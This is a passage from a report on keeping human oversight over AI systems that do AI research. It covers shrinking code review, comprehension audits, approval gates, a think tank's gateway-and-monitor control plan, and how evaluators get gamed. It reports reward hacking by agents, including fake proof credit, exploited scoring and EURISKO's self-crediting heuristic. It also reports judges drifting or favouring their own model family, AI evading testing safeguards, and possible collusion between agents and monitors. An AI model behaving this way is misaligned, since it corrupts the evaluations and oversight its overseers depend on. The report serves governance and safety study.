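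By the end of the study period, the median regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed by another person hardly moved, staying at about 80% where the researchers found no trace of AI. It was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with AI involvement, although that gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. But reviewers left far fewer comments per line of code. The rate fell from about four comments per thousand lines in early 2024 to 1.8 in June 2026 for changes with no trace of AI, and to 1.4 for changes that AI had helped to write.

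Part of that fall comes from the changes getting bigger. For changes with no trace of AI, the study's totals work out to about 1.4 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, while the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600. Reviewers could have been paying less attention, but automated reviewers may also have caught the simple mistakes first, and the line counts include generated files that nobody would normally read. The researchers could trace AI in only 17% of recent changes, which is a minimum because many tools leave no mark.

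The problem is worse among the 42 accounts the study calls fleet operators, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, while the share of their changes that a person reviewed fell from about half to 20%. Among projects that were active throughout, the reviewed share fell only to 44%, so much of the drop comes from changes in which projects were sampled. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone and did not check whether they used AI.

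No leading developer publishes comparable figures, so the evidence from inside the companies is mostly what staff say. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2026 that researchers were losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research". Selsam added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another had produced. roon thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Anthropic quoted an employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

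Three remarks can't show how common the problem is, but they differ sharply from what Anthropic's staff said not long before. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, and many described checking Claude's output closely. But their habits were already changing. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in each session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

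Anthropic has since reported that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and offers this as evidence that Claude's code works. The code probably does work better, but the correction rate would also fall if people stopped checking it.

### What people understand of code that AI wrote

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because operators lose skills they no longer use. Some of Anthropic's engineers have the same worry. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision," because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. One engineer explained that people who track down a hard bug by hand read a lot of unrelated code and learn how the system works, but they learn less when Claude goes straight to the problem. Others were unconcerned, and one said the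 skills would come back if anyone needed them.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant, which was able to write complete answers. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group was not significantly faster. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

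How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants who just pasted in what it wrote finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. These groups are far too small to prove anything, but they suggest that people can use AI heavily and still understand the work if they spend a few more minutes on it, which a team under pressure will be tempted to skip.

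Learning a new library differs from reviewing an agent's work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying review by testing people on their own code. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited the files directly and showed each edit for approval. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves.

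The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it worked. Among them, the seven who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on these questions, and the six who let edits through without a decision averaged 62%, though the first group had started out knowing more about web programming. Both groups scored below the average for students who had written their own code. With the agent, novices handed in work as accurate as the experts', so a manager who saw only the finished pages could not have told who understood them.

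AI can also help people work on code they don't know. In *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026), participants with a moderate grasp of a system seemed able to finish changes with AI that people without AI could not. They still struggled to understand the system accurately and to debug their solutions. AI may also weaken people's sense of responsibility. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 45% of their submitted code their own, compared with 81% for students who had only Google.

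These experiments all used short tasks, and the participants were mostly students or hired programmers. An engineer who has worked on the same system for years starts with far more knowledge and will lose it slowly. But the engineer gained much of that knowledge by writing code, and new staff may never get the same practice.

A person's approval adds safety only if that person would have refused a bad change. Suppose eight of the team's 800 weekly changes contain a serious flaw that the tests do not catch. A reviewer who understands the code might stop six of them, while one who approves anything that passes the tests will stop none, even though the records will show that a person reviewed every change. In AI research, such a flaw might occur because an agent did half the job and then made the test pass, or because it followed an instruction whose author had left something out. To notice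 either, a reviewer has to know what the code was supposed to do.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, makes careful review even harder. Most AI-written code works, so after fifty good changes, reading the next one closely feels like a waste of time. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias. Putting the reviewer's name next to each approval may therefore help a little. Even a hurried reviewer may spot a command that deletes a database, but they are less likely to notice a subtle error in how a model is learning.

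### Automated code review

The obvious remedy is to let AI do the reviewing too, since a company can add computing power faster than it can train engineers. If AI took over half of the review in the first example, the limit on the total speed-up would rise from tenfold to twentyfold.

The best evidence for this is a test in which Anthropic's automated reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer may do better on ordinary mistakes. This is a strong reason to run it on every change, but it does not show that people can stop reviewing.

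Suppose a company's code contains 100 bugs, and its engineers catch 60 and miss 40. An automated reviewer that catches a third of the missed bugs leaves about 27. If the engineers then stop reviewing, the result depends on how many of their 60 the automated reviewer would also have caught. It would need to catch 47 of them to match the engineers alone, and all 60 to match both together. Anthropic tested the reviewer on bugs that people had missed, so the results don't show how well it finds the bugs that people catch.

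People also tend to notice bugs that cause incidents on a public website, because something stops working and users complain. But an error that makes a training experiment misleading may never cause an incident. A second copy may also repeat the first one's misreading, as with Claude's ratings of automation levels.

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review should support human understanding until someone shows that AI review is good enough to replace it. They point to a startup called Recursive and a research programme by Lu and colleagues, which already aim to automate AI research without human inspection. Both groups acknowledge that making this safe is an unsolved problem.

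### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent auditors without AI help. If they can't, the developer would not be allowed to release anything that depends on that work. Regulators already examine pilots and nuclear plant operators, though scientists understand aircraft and reactors much better than they understand AI models.

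The auditors need as much technical knowledge as the company's experts. They first learn how the company works, then follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases. From these they choose "contributions", which are units of work that change the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, a different training recipe or the conclusion of an experiment. They choose some for their importance and others because of warning signs, such as a team that merges three times as much code while its review comments become rarer. They should also choose some at random to estimate how common failures are across the company.

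The auditors study the code, results and decision records before they tell the team about the audit, and they give too little notice for the team to learn the work from scratch. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, they ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed along the way. Staff may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or suggest answers. Staff must also say if they learned something only after approving the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time.

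The team as a whole must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process that led to it, and must know the results well. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Nobody in the industry can fully do that, so no team could pass if it were required.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the exam with an invented case. A team has a tool that tries out training settings and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, people reviewed every change, and all the tests passed. The team lead explains the design well and says that the tool ignores runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where it does this, a colleague finds that the tool instead fills in the missing scores with the median from completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore beat runs that finished. Nobody knows whether this has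 happened, and the team fails the exam.

In a second invented case, an engineer got a strange benchmark result, reran the test and reported the second result. The auditors find the engineer's reasoning weak, but the team passes with recommendations because the engineer knows what happened and which questions remain open. Passing therefore shows that staff understand their work, even if the work has faults.

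| Grade | When auditors give it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can answer adequately on every important point | The team may get optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical area, or an expert has left | A manager must close the gap by a deadline, and the auditors check |
| Failure | There is one critical gap, or a pattern of weak understanding in something important | The developer halts every release that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the auditors verify a fix |
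| Unable to assess | The meeting does not happen in time | The same hold applies until it does |

A team can appeal, but the hold stays in place during the appeal. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and the company withdraws the affected releases. Individual staff face no punishment, which gives them less reason to bluff. The hold also has to cover internal use, because that is where a new model starts work on its successor.

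### How many audits are enough

Let p be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. A contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure, d, is what remains:

d = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of audits:

n = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 25% of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one that does, n is 16.01, which rounds up to 17 audits. The table gives the numbers for other failure rates.

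| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The main attraction of audits is that the number needed does not depend on the number of contributions, which does not appear in the formula. A company that produces eight times as much work needs no more audits to detect the same failure rate, whereas reviewing all of that work would take eight times as long.

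Audits are much weaker against rare failures. If 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 42% chance of finding nothing wrong. A clean set of 17 is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 25%, but poor evidence that it is below 5%. At low rates, auditors have to rely on warning signs to decide where to look. Finding one failure also leaves the others in place, which would be about 49 in a company with 1,000 contributions and a 5% failure rate.

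The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognise only half, they need 35 audits instead of 17 for the same 99% chance at a 25% failure rate. It also assumes that audits are chosen at random, so ten audits of the same team would reveal little about the rest of the company.

### Cost, cramming and the lack of a trial

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. The trial would need roughly 1,000 hours from the auditors and 150 hours from the developer's staff, or about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. At that rate, 90 audits in one quarter would keep about eight auditors busy full time. A leading AI company could easily afford this. Finding the auditors would be harder, since few people have the necessary expertise and many of them already work for the companies that would be audited.

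The estimate leaves out the extra time teams would spend keeping up with their agents' work, which is greater than the time it counts. A team that might face an audit has to understand all of its important work, because it doesn't know which part the auditors will choose. Staff need not read every line, but they must follow what their agents do more closely, and the time this takes does not shrink as the agents get faster. Amdahl's law therefore still limits how much faster the team can work, even though the audits themselves avoid that limit. Developers would notice slower progress, and some would press for easier exams. But if staff can pass only by slowing down, they had been approving work faster than they could understand it.

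Staff might also cheat. In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another platform where they could record people's screens, and saw no further cheating. A team whose release is at stake has a much stronger motive to cheat than a programmer earning a flat fee, so auditors should hold the exam in person or record it.

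Cramming is harder to rule out. Short notice limits it, and follow-up questions can expose a rehearsed answer, as they did in the invented case of the training tool. Auditors can also compare what the team tells them with notes from the time of the decision. A team that regularly studies its agents' work before approving it, in case of an audit, is doing what the audit is meant to encourage.

No frontier developer has tried any of this. Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading rules are immature, and propose a first trial in which a failure would not block a release. Two auditors would grade each team separately, and the trial would succeed on this point if they agreed at least 90% of the time, though agreement alone would not show that they were right. Bodkin and colleagues also accept that if the auditors found no gaps, the trial could not show whether the staff understood their work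 very well or the exam was too easy. A developer could find out by secretly including a few people who have never read the work, because the exam is too easy if the auditors pass them.

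## Choosing which steps must wait for human approval

An approval gate stops work until a named person or body agrees that it can continue, whereas a comprehension audit examines work that staff have already approved. Reviewers can properly examine only a fraction of what agents produce, so a developer has to choose which steps should require approval. Gates on harmless steps leave reviewers less time for the dangerous ones.

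### Four ways to place human decisions

Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves every action an agent takes, such as running a command or editing a file. This catches mistakes that are visible in a single action, like a command that would delete a dataset, before they do harm. It is poor at catching problems spread over many actions, because the reviewer sees only one action at a time.

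Requiring approval for every action also takes a great deal of staff time. Suppose 100 agents each take one action a minute, and a person needs ten seconds to approve each one. The agents would produce 6,000 requests an hour, enough to keep 17 people constantly busy. Ten seconds is too short to understand much, and nearly every request is harmless, so people soon approve by habit. Some stop deciding at all, as six students in the tic-tac-toe experiment did.

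A developer can save most of the effort of reviewing agents' actions by sorting the actions into risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines these as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which precautions and responses apply. The paper's tiers grade whole AI systems, but the same method works for agents' actions. Suppose 100 agents take 48,000 actions in an eight-hour day, and one in a thousand is consequential enough to need half an hour of a person's time. Those 48 decisions would take 24 hours of work, which three people could complete in the same day.

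The tiers catch only what people recognised as dangerous when they drew them up. If 5% of the consequential actions are put in too low a tier, two or three a day will go ahead without review. Tiers also loosen over time, because every team has reasons to think its usual changes belong in a lower tier, and each request that goes through without trouble becomes an argument for not asking next time. An engineer or an agent can also split a large change into small ones that each count as routine. It helps if someone outside the team controls the list of what belongs in each tier, and reviewers sometimes look at a week of routine changes together.

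If people approve only each new model generation, they make far fewer decisions and can spend days on each. They can catch a flawed training plan or bad behaviour in the finished model, but they miss whatever happens between generations, including improvements that need no new model, such as those MiniMax's M2.7 made to its software scaffold. A company can also avoid review by calling a new model an update, unless the rule defines a generation by its training or its capabilities.

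Requiring approval after training becomes a weaker check over time because the company has already paid for the training and made plans that depend on the model. Refusing would waste months of work, so reviewers will be tempted to approve the model with a few conditions. Requiring approval before the training run avoids some of this pressure, since refusing then costs much less.

The least demanding arrangement is intervention by exception, in which agents carry on unless a person objects or a monitor flags a problem. Boris Cherny calls this "monitor by exception". It catches problems that somebody set an alarm for, if a person reads the alarm in time. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs without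 proving anything, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix, but people read the complaints only after the contest had collapsed, about half an hour after the discovery.

The organisers had all the information they needed, but it arrived faster than they read it. Someone who checks a dashboard once every eight hours has about a 6% chance of looking during any particular half hour. Intervention by exception therefore suits work that people can still undo the next morning. It becomes less reliable when false alarms lead staff to ignore real ones, or when everyone starts treating a dashboard with no alerts as approval.

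### What makes a step worth stopping for

For ordinary mistakes, the case for a gate depends mostly on how hard the step is to reverse. A rough formula for the time a gate saves, on average, is:

expected saving = chance that the change is bad × chance that the reviewer stops it × extra time lost if people find out later

Suppose an agent edits a plotting script. Suppose also that 5% of such edits are bad, a reviewer would stop three quarters of those, and a bad edit takes an hour to fix later. Requiring approval then saves an average of about two minutes per edit, which doesn't justify half an hour of review. Now suppose the agent changes the filter that selects training data for a successor model. Perhaps only 1% of these changes are bad and reviewers stop only half of those, but a bad one that gets through means 60 days of retraining. Requiring approval then saves an average of about seven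 hours per change, which justifies a wait of an hour or two. In both cases, if the reviewer approves everything, requiring approval only adds delay.

A change also gets harder to reverse as other work comes to depend on it, as happened with the data filter that spread to a dozen experiments overnight. The best time to require human approval is just before other work starts to depend on the change. Agents can then try out ideas freely on isolated copies, and a person decides what enters the shared code or the recipe for the next model.

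The formula does not work for changes to the training process, the evaluator or the monitors, because these affect whether people will notice later mistakes. Suppose an agent shortens a test to make it run faster, and the shorter version misses a common fault. Every later change passes more easily, and staff see scores that look better. Nobody can estimate how much time would be lost by finding the problem late, because people may never find it. Such a change needs approval even if it is a single line that anyone could undo in seconds. Amazon's researchers went further with their automated training system and did not let the meta agent edit its standing rules.

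Another reason to require approval is that a step would give agents more access, such as an internet connection, passwords, extra computing power or permission to start other agents. Each grant tends to be small and sensible. For example, an engineer might let an agent download files because it can't install a library. After a year of such grants, the agent may have a combination of permissions that nobody would have approved all at once. Reviewers therefore need to see the full list of what an agent will be able to do, as well as the latest addition. Setting permissions to expire would make somebody reconsider them periodically.

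Creating or promoting a successor meets all of these criteria. Training one is expensive to redo, the new model will do the next round of research, and it will probably inherit the permissions of the model it replaces. Creating a model and promoting it need separate decisions. A finished model cannot influence its own successor until it is put to work, so the decision to promote it is the last point at which refusal is fairly simple.

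Applied to the development cycle, the criteria leave most of the daily work free of gates:

| Step | Does it wait for a person? |
|---|---|
| Choosing a goal | Yes, and people still make most of these decisions |
| Proposing a change | No, because there is nothing to undo yet |
| Writing the code | Only if it alters training, the evaluator or the monitors |
| Running the experiment | Only if it needs new access or more computing power than people agreed to |
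| Judging the result | Only if the result will enter shared code or a successor's recipe |
| Training a successor | Always |
| Using it inside the company | Always |

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a plan in December 2026 that combines several of these arrangements. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) summarise the plan and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had tried before to build a practical, integrated system for managing recursive self-improvement under human oversight. They consider a moratorium the obvious alternative, but it would work only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agreed to it and others could verify their compliance. Ginns, Preston and Murray see no such agreement coming.

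The plan is easiest to follow through one example. Suppose an agent wants to change how its company will train the next model.

1. Before the project starts, human researchers sort the actions they expect into risk tiers. Routine work can run at full speed. A change to the training process, or to the evaluations that will judge the next model, goes into a higher tier because it is harder to reverse.
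2. The agent works in a sandbox and can affect the outside world only through a single gateway. The gateway is ordinary digital infrastructure and not an AI model. It permits only operations that people have approved in advance, and it can stop any action at once.
3. Because this change is not routine, people must receive a written case for it and sign it off.
4. A monitoring model from the same AI provider checks the action before it happens, as it does with every action. A second monitor, from a different provider, must also agree. For routine work, the second monitor checks only samples.
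5. The gateway carries out the operation. The agent cannot propose one action and run another, because it has no other way to act.
6. The gateway, not the agent, writes the action into a tamper-evident record, and a copy goes outside the company.
7. When the new model is ready, a person must sign off again before it can replace the old one.

A common way to make a record tamper-evident is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and from the code before it. If someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. A person with full control of the record could recalculate them all, but the new codes would differ from those in the outside copy.

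Any of the monitoring systems can freeze a run without human approval, but only a human member of an external review panel can release the freeze, and nobody inside the company can overrule the panel. The second monitor reports to this panel, which reports to a government body and can bypass the company's board. Ginns and colleagues want monitors from two providers because a model from the same family as the agent may share its blind spots or collude with it. They also add a supervisory monitor, internal and external auditors, a team to review escalated cases, and protections for whistleblowers.

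The plan sensibly makes work quick to stop and slow to restart, so a monitor can be cautious when uncertain. The gateway also blocks any operation that people have not approved in advance, which protects against dangers nobody thought to list. But research requires new operations, so staff will keep asking to add them to the approved list. If reviewing those requests becomes a chore, the list will grow until it permits nearly everything. A broad entry such as "run code in the sandbox" already permits a great deal.

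Frequent freezes would create similar pressure. If agents took 48,000 actions a day and the monitors wrongly froze a run after one in 10,000 of them, about five runs a day would stop until someone outside the company investigated. The panel would need technically skilled people on call day and night. Otherwise, the company would push for less sensitive monitors, or panel members would start releasing runs without much investigation.

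An AI agent may be the only one that knows a proposed change well enough to write the case for approving it, and a capable model can write a persuasive case for a bad idea. Reviewers should therefore be able to rerun the main experiment and ask for the results that count against the change. A developer can also test its reviewers by occasionally submitting a case with a deliberate, serious flaw. If reviewers never refuse a proposal, all the proposals might have been good, but approval of the deliberately flawed ones would show that sign-off had become routine.

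Ginns and colleagues tested their structure on five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems have already done in real experiments. They judged that it would stop three before they took effect, but not the other two in time. This is limited evidence, because they were assessing their own design and only on paper. Such a test can show whether a design contains a control that ought to stop an incident, but not how often a tired reviewer or a deceived monitor would let one through.

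The two failures are still informative, because some incidents took effect even though the plan has a monitor check every action in advance. Gates are not well suited to catching harm that builds up from steps that each look routine, or that appears only once an approved change is in use. So a developer that relies on gates must also keep copies of its code, data and models from before each major change, and know what has been built since.

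No company could carry out the whole plan alone. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would have to be willing, or legally required, to let another provider's model inspect its research. The government body at the top doesn't exist yet. A developer could build the sandbox, the gateway, the tiers and the record by itself, but without the outside panel, its own managers could lift any freeze.

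### Where routine development ends

A rule that every successor needs approval works only if it defines "successor" well. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, is working on the related problem of where ordinary AI development turns into something that needs stronger safeguards. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then using the improved version to make further improvements.

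By that definition, an agent that tunes another model's training is doing routine development, unless that model then takes over the tuning. MiniMax's M2.7 came closer to going beyond routine development when it rewrote the scaffold it uses for programming.

In the blog post *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, asks how to distinguish routine development from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Her approach assesses a whole set-up, whereas the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's tiers sort individual actions. The same model may need few approval gates when one engineer uses it to fix bugs, but many when a thousand copies of it can edit tests and start training runs. A developer could use both methods, first deciding which projects need gates and then which actions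 within them need a person's approval.

The line will be hard to draw because there may be no obvious moment when a company crosses it. The Institute for Security and Technology expects self-improvement to come through many compounding gains in models, tools and the systems that coordinate agents. If reviewers compare each set-up only with last month's, every step will look minor. They should compare each set-up with a fixed baseline, such as the last one that people examined in full.

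The institute says there is still no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. For now, each developer that wants a threshold has to set its own. The institute hopes to identify practical thresholds with developers, evaluators and government bodies.

Scientists proposed a much simpler line in 2024. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), rules out any AI that can replicate itself, improve itself or make new systems of similar or greater ability "without explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS brings together Chinese and Western researchers and met in Beijing on 10–11 March that year, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended, according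 to the hosts' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

As written, the rule is stricter than the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's plan. The rule has no routine tier in which self-improvement can go ahead unattended. It also requires human assistance, so a manager's signature would not be enough if agents did all the work. And it covers what a system is able to do, so a developer would have to withhold the means of self-improvement, not just forbid it.

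The rule was easy for developers to follow in early 2024, when people still did nearly all the work, but it is harder to apply now. Amazon's agents ran four rounds of training unattended, under rules that people had set beforehand. People could disagree about whether setting those rules counts as assistance, or as explicit approval of everything the agents then did. They could also disagree about whether agents "improve themselves" when they train a different model. A company could therefore choose the interpretation that suits it and still claim to respect the red line.

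IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, addresses part of this problem. It would require developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross such lines. A developer would then have to convince a regulator and could no longer rely on its own reading of the rule.

Governments have so far endorsed something looser than mandatory approval. In September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards. More than 27 heads of state and government signed it, calling for AI to remain under human control. In November, Britain proposed an international agreement for its G20 presidency. The agreement's first guardrail, according to the Prime Minister's Office's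 *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is AI that does what people want, where "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". A developer could meet this guardrail by intervening only when something goes wrong, without asking anyone's permission to train a successor.

Some civil-society groups want governments to go further. In their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. They object that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and ask governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. They also want developers to prove to an authority that their most capable models, including those used only internally, meet safety requirements.

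### What a sign-off costs

The price of a gate depends on how fast the work around it moves. If building and testing a new model takes c days and the sign-off takes w days, the sign-off's share of the total time is:

share = w ÷ (c + w)

A five-day sign-off takes up 4% of the total time when added to a 120-day cycle (5 ÷ 125), but 33% when added to a 10-day cycle (5 ÷ 15). The last column of the table shows how short the sign-off would have to be to stay at 4%.

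| Length of the cycle | Share taken by a five-day sign-off | Sign-off that takes 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 4% | 5 days |
| 30 days | 14% | 30 hours |
| 10 days | 33% | 10 hours |
| 5 days | 50% | 5 hours |
| 1 day | 83% | 1 hour |

A five-day approval gate reduces a developer's output by about one new model every eight years if development cycles last 120 days, and by about twelve a year if they last 10. The reviewers' work is the same in both cases, and a model built in ten days is not necessarily easier to understand. If managers insist on keeping the delay at 4% of the cycle, reviewers will have ten hours to do five days' work, and they will probably sign off without finishing it.

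These short cycles are hypothetical, but some people expect them. Hamza Chaudhry, announcing the Future of Life Institute's support for the Institute for Security and Technology project, predicted that recursive self-improvement "will compress years of AI development into days". At that speed, the time needed for human sign-off would determine how fast the whole process could go.

The delay that a human sign-off adds may be a reason to require one. In *Delayed Neutrons*, Pesce (2026) compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, where a small fraction of the neutrons emerge seconds late, which slows changes in the chain reaction enough for operators to control it. Pesce argues that AI development has stayed governable because delays slow it to a pace at which institutions can act, and that those delays are now eroding. A five-day sign-off would deliberately restore one of those delays.

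A developer can reduce the time lost waiting for approval without rushing the decision. Reviewers can study the training recipe and logs while the run is still going, and leave only the final test results for the end. Other projects can continue during the review as long as they don't use the new model. The developer could also build fewer models with larger improvements in each, but every approval would then cover a bigger jump in capability, so a mistake would matter more.

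Competition is harder to deal with. If a development cycle takes 10 days and human approval adds five, a rival that doesn't wait for approval finishes three models in the time a careful developer takes to finish two. The careful developer is unlikely to keep the five-day wait for long unless an agreement or law makes its rivals wait too.

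## Keeping the tests outside the improving system's control

People sign off at only a few points in each cycle, and at every other point the evaluator determines which changes are kept. When engineers read every change, tests were one safeguard among several, and somebody could notice if a test gave an excellent score to a change that made no sense. Without that review, any change that raises the score goes into the next cycle, and the next agents build on it.

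Some evaluators are much harder to fool than others. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, highest. Tests that run code come next. They are reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. AI models that act as judges are weaker, and a model's confidence in its own answer is the weakest signal. The survey found that systems improve themselves most convincingly where they can use the stronger evaluators. But these evaluators cover only a small part of what a developer wants from a new model. For example, a proof checker can't establish that a model gives honest advice.

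The survey also describes an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. With no outside check, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single verification step in the third round restarted progress.

### EURISKO

Self-improving programs were gaming their evaluators long before language models existed. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built EURISKO, a program that used heuristics (rules of thumb) and could write new ones, including heuristics for finding heuristics. The fleets it designed for a space-battle game won a national tournament in 1981, and it won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

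EURISKO gave each heuristic a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, based on how useful it had been. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that H59, one of the first heuristics the program wrote, quickly reached 999. His team was excited but could not see what was so good about it. After watching it closely, they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture.

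This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. Lenat eventually fixed this by adding a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. Another bad heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should delete them. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first EURISKO deleted.

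According to LessWrong, Lenat left EURISKO running each night, checked it in the morning, and sometimes removed errors by hand. That worked because a person could still read a suspicious heuristic and figure out what it did.

### How evaluators fail

H59 is an early example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. Current agents do it in subtler ways. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, people wrote the scoring rule. Wen and colleagues took the programs for the coding task from many language models so that one model's style would not reveal the answers, but an agent learned to group the programs by the model that wrote them and then worked out which groups were more often correct.

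Other agents trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next generation. Limiting how often agents could submit answers stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and used the tricks again.

More optimisation can make a good evaluator misleading. Chen and colleagues cite research on reward models (models trained to predict which outputs people would prefer) which found that if a system keeps optimising for the predicted score, true quality rises at first and then falls. A developer who finds that the score matches true quality early in a run therefore can't assume that it still will later.

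Developers often use an AI judge for work that no program can check, and training can change the judge along with the system it grades. If the judge's standards loosen by half a point per cycle, ten cycles without progress will look like a gain of five points. The Chinese overview *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (Huxiu, 2026) reports this kind of drift in Meta-Rewarding, a training method in which a second judge grades the first. The second judge gradually came to favour high scores.

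Chen and colleagues report that when a judge shares its weights with the system it grades, training can give the largest rewards to the mistakes the model is most confident about. Judges also inflate scores for other models in their own family, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025). Adding more AI judges does not necessarily help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models grading one another can increasingly agree while moving away from human judgement, for example by preferring fluent answers to accurate ones.

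Freezing the judge prevents only some of this. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge's verdicts can stop matching people's when the cases change. A judge that people checked on short scripts may be unreliable once agents submit whole training systems.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), four AI reviewers graded papers by the same AI writer, and one accepted 2% of them while another accepted 81%. Agents that can choose their judge may choose a lenient one. R&D World describes autonomous research agents that gave too much weight to the most lenient of their review tools and cited it in their final reports.

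Tests can also leak into training without anyone copying the questions. An agent learns a little about the test from each score it receives, and with unlimited submissions, as in Anthropic's experiment, it can fit its work to those particular questions.

A test also fails when models become too good for it, and this is less obvious because nobody has to cheat. When Iacob and colleagues kept the evaluation fixed, a long search stalled because all the strong candidates scored about the same. Small random differences can then decide which one wins, and the scores are little help in judging whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Whoever replaces the test has to decide again what counts as better. Iacob and colleagues describe two new coding benchmarks. GPT-5.5 does better on the one whose tasks are rewritten so that models can't have memorised them, and Claude does better on the one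 that tests whether code is good enough to merge.

### The AIDE² run

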